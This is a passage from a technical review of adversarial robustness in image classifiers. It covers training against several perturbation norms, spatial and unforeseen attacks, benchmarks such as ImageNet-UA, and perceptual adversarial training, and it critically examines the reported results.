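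The law also assumes isoperimetry, roughly that any function with a gentle slope takes nearly the same value on most inputs. This holds for Gaussian data in many dimensions but is unproven for photographs. More and colleagues report that Wu, Huang and Zhang removed the assumption in 2023 and obtained a minimum slope of order n^(1/d). With n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 values per image, that expression equals 1.004, and ten times more images would hardly change it.

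More and colleagues (2026) connected the law to the robust generalisation gap. To their minimum gap for networks that fit noise, they added an upper limit for functions with a given slope, which falls as the number of training images grows. Together, the two results force a network that fits noise to have a steep slope. With unlimited images, the slope must be at least

(σ − √R)/ρ,

where σ² is now the label noise, R the loss on clean training images and ρ the ℓ2 budget. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.09 and ρ = 0.5, the minimum slope is 0.4. The budget affects the result only when they restrict the analysis to functions with a small robust loss.

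Their theorem covers squared loss, whereas classifiers normally use cross-entropy, and they report no experiments. It also gives no guarantee until a term proportional to n^(−1/d) falls below σ² − R, which is 0.16 in the example. If the constant in front of that term were 1, the theorem would require about 10²⁴⁴⁵ training images for a problem with 3,072 inputs. Even if photographs varied in only 20 dimensions, it would require about 10¹⁶.

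## Training for one norm and being attacked in another

The leading CIFAR-10 scores are measured against an attacker who can change every colour value by up to 8/255. They may not hold against an attacker who uses another budget or another norm. A different budget is the simpler case because, within the same norm, a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

### A different budget in the same norm

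Every change of at most 4/255 is also a change of at most 8/255, so a network that withstands the larger budget on an image also withstands the smaller one. However, training with too large a budget lowers accuracy on clean and lightly altered images, while too small a budget leaves the network vulnerable to larger changes.

Hou and Liu (2026) measured both effects in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version with PGD-20. The last row shows their own method, TCN.

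| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| TCN | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The network trained at 1/255 loses more than half its robust accuracy when the attacker uses 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 trails by 6.5 points when the attacker uses 1/255.

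TCN (Threat Conditional Network) takes the budget ε as an extra input. A small side network converts ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel, and the features F(x) become

(1 + Γ(ε))·F(x) + B(ε).

Training draws ε at random from the five budgets, with extra weight on clean images. The side network adds 4.6% to the number of parameters.

TCN has the best figure in four of the five columns, all but clean images, but its scores apparently assume that the user supplies the attacker's budget. A user can set it for clean images and get 93.9% accuracy, or set it for 8/255 and get 45.2% under attack. Getting both requires knowing which images an attacker has altered.

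The baseline at 8/255 also looks weak. It scored 43.1%, which is close to what Wu and colleagues measured at the end of PGD training and almost ten points below their best epoch, so early stopping might have improved it more than TCN did. With a wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TCN scored only 21.8% at 8/255, while the network trained at that budget scored 39.6%. This result conflicts with Hou and Liu's claim in the abstract that TCN matches or surpasses specialised networks.

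### How budgets in different norms overlap

Budgets in different norms are usually not nested. Each of the usual ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets for CIFAR images permits some changes that each of the others forbids. At the corners of the ℓ∞ box, where every colour value changes by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of 96, eight times the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. That ℓ1 budget allows twelve colour values to change by their full range, far more than the 8/255 allowed under ℓ∞.

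| Budget | Furthest one colour value can move | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255/255 | 1.0/255 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can make a faint change everywhere, whereas an ℓ1 attacker can make a strong change in a few places. Two linear classifiers show why resisting one need not help against the other. The spread-out classifier is the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of 0.01. The concentrated one has a single weight of 0.554 and ignores all other inputs. Both weight vectors have the same Euclidean length. The table shows how far each attacker can shift the score:

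| Classifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Concentrated | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Suppose both classifiers give every image a score of 0.5 in the correct direction. The ℓ∞ attack then flips all of the spread-out classifier's answers and none of the concentrated classifier's. The ℓ1 attack does the reverse, provided the one colour value that the concentrated classifier uses can change enough without leaving its valid range.

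The ℓ2 attack flips neither, which follows from an inequality that holds for any weights: ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁·‖w‖∞. If A is the largest shift in the score under an ℓ∞ budget ε∞, and B the largest under an ℓ1 budget ε₁, then an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of √(ε∞ε₁) can shift the score by at most √(AB), which never exceeds the larger of A and B. The usual budgets, ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 12, give an ℓ2 budget of √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61. If we ignore the limits on colour values, a linear classifier that withstands the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks therefore withstands any ℓ2 change up to 0.61, including the usual 0.5. This rule need not hold for deep networks, but it suggests that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness are the hard pair to combine.

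### A task where no classifier can resist both

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that for one artificial task even a non-linear classifier cannot resist both kinds of attack. The task uses the data distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can make all the weak features point to the wrong label but barely changes the strong one.

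An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can do the opposite, flipping the strong feature from 1 to −1 and leaving the weak ones unchanged.

The proof compares two attacked examples:

1. Start with an example labelled +1 and flip its weak features with the ℓ∞ attack. Its strong feature now looks like that of a +1 example and its weak features like those of a −1 example.
2. Start with an example labelled −1 and flip its strong feature with the ℓ1 attack. The result has exactly the same distribution as in step 1.
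3. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so whenever it answers one correctly it must get the other wrong. The same holds with the labels swapped.

Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and accuracy under the ℓ1 attack therefore add up to at most 100%. With the earlier numbers, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% under ℓ∞ and 5% under ℓ1. One that averages the weak features scores 0.1% under ℓ∞ and 99.9% under ℓ1. No classifier can average more than 50% across the two attacks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer can get 50%.

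Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The ℓ1 attack in the proof also completely reverses the most informative feature, and no single colour value in a photograph carries that much information. The theorem shows that a conflict between norms can exist, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is on photographs.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

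Tramèr and Boneh extended PGD training to several norms by attacking each training image once per norm. Their "max" scheme trains on the altered image with the highest loss, and their "average" scheme trains on all the altered images. If the ℓ∞ version of an image has a loss of 1.2 and the ℓ1 version a loss of 0.4, max training uses 1.2 and average training uses 0.8. The computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of norms.

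They also needed a better ℓ1 attack. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD makes slow progress because each step changes only the colour value with the steepest gradient. Their version changes more values per step, such as the 1% with the steepest gradients (about 31 values). When they kept this percentage fixed during training, the network overfitted and did not become robust in general. They solved this by drawing the percentage at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack. Robustness to one attack can therefore fail to carry over to another, even when both use the same norm and budget.

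On CIFAR-10 they used budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.84 in ℓ1, and tested a wide network on 1,000 images. Union accuracy is the share of images that survive every attack in the set:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
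| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The network trained in ℓ∞ lost most of its robustness under the ℓ1 attack. The network trained in ℓ1 did much better under the ℓ∞ attack, perhaps because its training attack could spread changes over hundreds of colour values.

If robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the other, a single network could score 71.0% and 66.2%, with a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. Max training's union accuracy was 5.1 points below that limit, and average training's was 6.8 points below. The two schemes differ by only 17 images, too few to rank them with confidence.

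The conflict is far milder than in the artificial task. The two attacks tended to succeed on the same images. If they had succeeded independently on the clean images that the max-trained network classifies correctly, its union accuracy would have been about 45% instead of 61.1%. Both schemes reached 100% accuracy in training, so a shortage of training images may explain part of the shortfall.

An attacker can also split the budget, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ budget and half of the ℓ1 budget on one image. Against a linear classifier this does not help, because the resulting shift is a weighted average of the two separate shifts. On CIFAR-10, splitting the budget lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh consider this consistent with nearly linear behaviour, but union accuracy still slightly overstates robustness to mixed attacks.

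### Masked gradients on handwritten digits

Combining norms in training reduced accuracy much more on MNIST. Networks trained for a single norm and attacked in that same norm scored 91.1% for ℓ∞, 78.5% for ℓ1 and 71.8% for ℓ2. The max-trained network had a union accuracy of 52.4%, 19 points below the lowest of those figures.

Masked gradients partly explain why the network trained only in ℓ∞ did so well under ℓ2 PGD. It scored 78.1%, better than the 74.7% of the network trained in ℓ2, but a decision-based attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its score to 14.0%.

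The threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network explain the discrepancy. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most background pixels are at 0, where the filter's gradient is zero, so PGD has no gradient to indicate which pixels to raise. This hardly matters within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, because no background pixel can cross the threshold. But an ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise up to 44 pixels to 0.3, and a search without gradients can find useful ones.

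The max-trained network learned the same thresholds, although it also trained on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Those attacks used gradients, so the network could lower its training loss by making its gradients less useful to them. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking by itself. Anyone who trains for several norms should include gradient-free attacks in the evaluation.

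### Cheaper ways to train for three norms

Later methods tried to get more union accuracy from less computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a step suited to each norm at every PGD iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The paper compares MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's networks without restarting the attacks, on the grounds that the earlier evaluation mentioned no restarts. But Tramèr and Boneh describe 20 restarts for CIFAR-10, so the comparison may favour MSD.

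Croce and Hein proposed extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021). E-AT picks either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random for each attack and leaves out ℓ2, so it takes about as much computation as training for one norm. A short period of fine-tuning with E-AT can also make a network that is already robust in one norm robust in several.

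Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found a problem with such fine-tuning. When they took a network trained in ℓ∞ and trained it on ℓ1 images, it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch. RAMP tries to preserve that robustness with an extra term in the loss:

1. For each training image, make an ℓ∞ adversarial example and an ℓ1 one.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on whichever has the higher loss, as in max training.
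3. If the network classifies the ℓ∞ example correctly, add λ times the KL divergence from its probabilities to those for the ℓ1 example.

Suppose the network gives cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the ℓ∞ version of a cat photograph, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the ℓ1 version. The higher cross-entropy is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.21. With λ = 2, the loss is 1.20 + 2 × 0.21 = 1.62. If the network had misclassified the ℓ∞ version, RAMP would have left out the divergence, because matching a wrong answer would not help.

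When training from scratch, RAMP also trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial ones in each epoch. It then compares the two updates layer by layer. If they point in similar directions, RAMP multiplies the clean update by the cosine of the angle between them and averages the result with the adversarial update. If they conflict, it drops the clean update for that layer. Adding only this step to ℓ∞ training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

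Jiang and Singh say they choose the pair of norms whose budgets enclose the largest volumes, which they identify as ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for the usual budgets. But by the standard volume formulas, the ℓ1 budget of 12 encloses the smallest volume of the three in 3,072 dimensions. The inequality for linear classifiers is a better reason for choosing ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

The table gives AutoAttack results for an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for the three norms. SAT draws one of these norms at random. Each figure is a mean of five runs. Jiang and Singh took all the results except RAMP's from Croce and Hein.

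| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

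ℓ2 accuracy is never the lowest of the three, as the linear case suggests. Union accuracy stays within two points of ℓ∞ accuracy for every method, so improving ℓ1 accuracy alone hardly changes union accuracy.

RAMP's 0.6-point lead over max training is no larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.6 to 0.7 points for these two methods. Its advantages in clean accuracy and speed are clearer. With λ = 2, it matches max training's union accuracy with 1.7 points more clean accuracy, and an epoch takes 157 seconds instead of 219. E-AT takes only 78 seconds per epoch, but its union accuracy is about two points lower.

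Fine-tuning larger networks produced higher scores. A WideResNet-70-16 that others had trained in ℓ∞ with extra data reached a union accuracy of 53.3% with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, a small transformer reached 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT. That gain came from ℓ1, where RAMP's accuracy was 6.2 points higher, while its ℓ∞ and clean accuracy were each 2.4 points lower. Jiang and Singh compared RAMP only with E-AT on these larger networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain max training would also have achieved.

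The gap between single-norm and multi-norm robustness has persisted. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that worst-case accuracy across norms was on average 23.5 points below ℓ∞ accuracy. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were least accurate under ℓ1 attacks.

### S2O under three norms

Jin and colleagues added S2O to RAMP with a penalty strength of 0.3 and tested it on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10. They used two of Jiang and Singh's less common sets of budgets and did not report the customary set. Both sets have an ℓ1 budget of 12:

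| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The geometry explains which norm limits union accuracy. At the smaller budgets, the corners of the ℓ∞ box lie only 0.43 from the centre in ℓ2, so the ℓ2 budget covers every ℓ∞ change. The ℓ1 attack is the strongest there, and the union gain of 0.8 points is the gain in ℓ1. At the larger budgets, ℓ2 limits union accuracy, so S2O's largest improvement, 1.5 points in ℓ1, adds nothing to the union score, which rises by 0.4 points.

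These gains amount to 80 and 40 test images. RAMP's union accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs at the usual budgets. If Jin and colleagues ran each version once and the spread was similar, the smaller gain could easily be due to chance, and the larger one might be too.

S2O raised clean accuracy by about as much as union accuracy, so the boundary error (clean minus union accuracy) barely changed. It stayed at 27.2% at the smaller budgets and went from 37.3% to 37.4% at the larger ones. As in most of the single-norm tests, S2O increased the number of images classified correctly but did not make those classifications harder for an attack to change.

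Jin and colleagues call both union scores state of the art. For the smaller budgets, Jiang and Singh had already reported 60.1% on the same architecture by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network without S2O. Max training reached 60.0% in the same way. At those budgets, starting from a robust network helped slightly more than adding the penalty.

### Combining specialised networks

All of these methods train one set of weights on every norm at once. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the network for each norm and keep a running average of the copies' weights. They periodically reset every copy to that average so that the copies don't drift too far apart to combine. Each copy can use its own optimiser and learning rate, and a third copy can train on clean images.

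*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) keeps several specialists, called experts, in the final network, and a router controls how they are used for each image. The experts come from a curve through the space of possible weights. On CIFAR-100, this method reached a union accuracy of 18.23% over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

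Gains of three to four points are large for this problem, but the router is a new target for attackers, who could try to send an image to an expert that handles its perturbation badly. The scores therefore need to be tested with an adaptive attack aimed at the router. Even if they hold up, the model still misclassifies more than four out of five CIFAR-100 images under at least one of the three norms.

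## Attacks that no norm describes: rotations, distortions and unforeseen changes

Rotating a photograph slightly, or shifting it sideways by one pixel, can exceed all three norm budgets without hiding what the picture shows. Training against norm-bounded changes protects little against these attacks, but more against some other distortions.

### Why a small shift is a large change

Suppose a CIFAR image shows a plain object on a plain background. The object is 20 pixels tall with straight vertical sides, and each of its colour values differs from the background by 0.5. Moving the object sideways by one pixel changes a column of 20 pixels on each side. Each pixel has three colour values, so 120 values change by 0.5 each.

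| Norm | Size of the change | Usual budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.031 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5.48 | 0.5 | 11 |
| ℓ1 | 60 | 12 | 5 |

Training with an ℓ∞ budget large enough to include the shift would not work, because a budget of 0.5 also lets the attacker turn every image the same grey.

### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 combinations, few enough to try them all on every test image.

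| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | One random transformation | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the grid attack by only three points. But on MNIST it lowered accuracy to 1.2%, from 26.0% with ordinary training. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ changes, the drops in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

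They also checked whether the network failed because parts of the picture had moved out of the frame. They placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and retrained the network. The grid attack still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.6%.

Gradient attacks worked poorly here. On the ordinary network, 200 steps of gradient ascent on the angle and two shifts left accuracy at 62.7%, whereas trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst left it at 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient ascent gets stuck on them. This was not a problem in Mądry and colleagues' experiments with ℓ∞ changes. Testing spatial robustness only with gradients would overestimate it by 60 points in this case.

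The method in the last row of the table applies the min-max idea to this threat model. For each training image, it draws ten random transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the grid attack from 31.4% to 52.8% without lowering clean accuracy, while training on single random transformations reached only 32.9%. Classifying several randomly transformed copies of each test image and taking a majority vote raised the best results further, to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

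These gains required training on the same transformations used in the test, so they do not show how well a classifier resists attacks the defender has not anticipated.

### Scoring robustness to attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark for this question, called ImageNet-UA. It uses six attacks that the defender must not train on:

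- ℓ1 changes.
- Elastic, which warps the image smoothly.
- JPEG, which alters the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores instead of the pixels.
- Fog and Snow, which draw weather over the picture and adjust it to cause errors.
- Gabor, which overlays a striped noise pattern.

An Elastic budget of 4 and a Fog budget of 4 have nothing in common, so the attacks need calibrating. Kang and colleagues measured the strength of each attack by how well a network can do when it trains against that attack. For every attack and size, they trained networks on that attack with various budgets and recorded the best accuracy, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). They then chose six sizes per attack so that the ATA values fell in roughly the same way as they do for ℓ∞. A network's score against one attack is

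UAR = 100 × (sum of its six accuracies) / (sum of the six ATA values).

For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which sum to 402.3. A network with accuracies of 80, 70, 45, 20, 5 and 0 would score 100 × 220/402.3, or about 55. Testing several distortion sizes matters because an ℓ2-trained network looked robust to small Elastic distortions but failed under large ones. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

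They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100. This selection shows the main pattern:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score on the six held-out attacks (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 2400/255 together | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Robustness carries over to some extent. Training on ℓ2 changes alone more than tripled the score on the held-out attacks, with clear gains on all of them except Fog. But networks trained on a particular attack mostly scored above 80 against it, so a large gap remained. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the held-out score by almost 5, a drop that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed.

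Heavy augmentation, which means training on randomly distorted images without any attacker, helped less but preserved clean accuracy. AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each image, raised the held-out score of a 50-layer network from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

All these attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. That is harder than causing just any error, so an attacker who would accept any wrong class could probably get more images misclassified.

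### The larger benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet-UA in a 2023 revision, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters an image x according to a list of hidden settings δ, which PGD adjusts within a budget. In the Wood attack, for example, the settings control a pattern of concentric rings laid over the image.

The score, called UA2, is the mean accuracy over eight core attacks at medium strength: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch (which shifts colour channels in horizontal bars), Pixel (which makes parts of the image blocky) and Kaleidoscope (which overlays coloured shapes). The other eleven attacks are available for tuning a defence.

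Kaufmann and colleagues showed volunteers clean images and images attacked at that strength. The volunteers correctly identified 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones, so the attacks mostly leave the content recognisable. The exception was Glitch, where volunteers identified 80.2% of the images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

The last column below shows accuracy under whichever core attack did the most damage:

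| Network | Training | Clean | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix augmentation | 78.6% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, with extra images | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
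| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Pretrained without labels | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

UA2 is a mean, so it can be well above zero even when one attack always succeeds. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a UA2 of 19.2%, but an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would use JPEG and fool it every time. Union accuracy cannot be higher than the figure in the last column, which is close to zero for most of these networks.

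Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline, because it gives ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9% instead of 10.0%. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. JPEG may favour ℓ2 training because the transform it uses roughly preserves Euclidean length. These results are therefore weak evidence that ℓ2 robustness carries over more widely.

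The top score, DINOv2's 27.7%, is probably too high as well, because UA2 relies on plain PGD, which made this model look more robust than it was in ℓ∞ tests. DINOv2 had no adversarial training, yet it kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and doubling the budget lowered this by only a point. Both results suggested that PGD was too weak, and two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 0.0% even at 2/255.

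Gradients otherwise work well for these attacks, though not for rotations. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under the gradient version. Most of these attacks have many hidden settings, so random guesses rarely find a good combination.

### Deliberate and accidental distortions

Adversarial training improves accuracy on the worst version of a distortion but can reduce it on a typical one. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied their attacks with random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of images correctly and the ℓ2-trained one only 43.2%. When PGD optimised the settings, the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the ℓ2-trained one to 13.9%. AugMix, an augmentation method, improved on the ordinary network in both cases, reaching 59.1% with random settings and 3.5% with optimised ones. On these results, augmentation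 is the better choice for natural distortions such as real snow, and adversarial training is better when an attacker controls the distortion.

The two can be combined. On CIFAR-10, training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 gave a UA2 of 41.4%. Adding PixMix, an augmentation that mixes images with complex patterns, raised UA2 to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Generated images also seemed to help. Networks trained on 50 million of them reached a UA2 of about 51%, though with smaller training budgets than the networks they were compared with.

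Training for several norms gave a similar result. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to train on, reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this in their main text as a rise from 21.4%, the score of an ℓ2-trained network, but their appendix lists an ℓ∞-trained network at 39.8%. The gain over the better baseline is therefore 11 points instead of 30.

### Training within a perceptual distance

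If small rotations, recolourings and pixel changes all look minor to people, a defender could train against any change that looks minor. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried this by replacing the norm with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference.

To compute LPIPS, run two images through a trained network and record the activations of its layers. At every position in a layer, scale the list of channel activations to length 1. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is

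d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

For example, in a layer with one position and two channels, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) after scaling, so the distance between them is zero. Activations of (4, 3) become (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away. The measure therefore responds to the relative strengths of the features and ignores a change that strengthens them all by the same factor.

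Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS in a study with 14,000 human judgements. Participants saw two images for a second each and decided whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of pairs that participants called different correlated at 0.94 with LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective and changes only the limit on the attacker:

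min over θ of E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Because there is no simple projection onto this set of images, the attack maximises a loss minus λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε). The penalty is zero when the distance d is within ε and grows as d exceeds it. The distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training.

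The table gives CIFAR-10 results. The union covers ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv (which moves pixels smoothly) and ReColorAdv (which changes colours). The last column gives results against LPA, the strongest perceptual attack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
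| PAT, distance from the classifier | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT is the clearest case of robustness carrying over to new kinds of attack. It matched or beat the network trained on all four attacks, without training on any of them and in a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

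However, PAT's ℓ∞ accuracy was about 19 points below that of a specialised network. The version with the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 also lost 15 points of clean accuracy. PAT did not make the network robust even within its own threat model, since LPA left at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

The AlexNet version's score of 64.5% under StAdv looks too high, because a network trained on StAdv itself scored 53.9%. Gradient attacks worked poorly with rotations, and StAdv also moves pixels and relies on gradients, so it may have been too weak in training, testing or both.

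Kaufmann and colleagues later tested PAT with their eight attacks on ImageNet-100, and its lead shrank. PAT reached a UA2 of 26.2%, against 25.0% for the ℓ2-trained network in their detailed table and 22.6% for the best norm-trained baseline in their main text. How well PAT carries over to new attacks evidently depends on which attacks are tested.

### A bound on the loss under a new attack

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) looked for conditions under which robustness to a known attack implies robustness to a new one. Their argument uses Lipschitz constants, and a simple version takes only a few steps.

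The network consists of a feature extractor h followed by a last layer. If the last layer has Lipschitz constant K, features a distance D apart produce logits at most K·D apart. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the change in the logits.

1. Take an image x and the worst version x′ that the new attack can make. The features move by ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖.
2. The loss therefore rises by at most √2·K·‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ above the loss on the clean image.
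3. The known attack is allowed to leave the image unchanged, so the clean loss is no higher than the worst loss under the known attack.
4. Averaging over images gives

loss under the new attack ≤ loss under the known attack + √2·K·V_new,

where V_new, the variation, is the average over images of the furthest distance that the new attack can move the features. With K = 2 and V_new = 0.1, the new attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.28.

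The defender can't measure V_new before the attack exists, but can measure V_known, the same quantity for the known attack. Robustness therefore carries over to the new attack if the loss under the known attack is low, V_known is small, and the new attack can't move the features much further than the known one.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the features were linear in the colour values, V_new would be at most a fixed multiple of V_known. For the one-pixel shift described earlier and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the multiple would be about 16, so reducing V_known from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the limit on V_new from 1.6 to 0.16.

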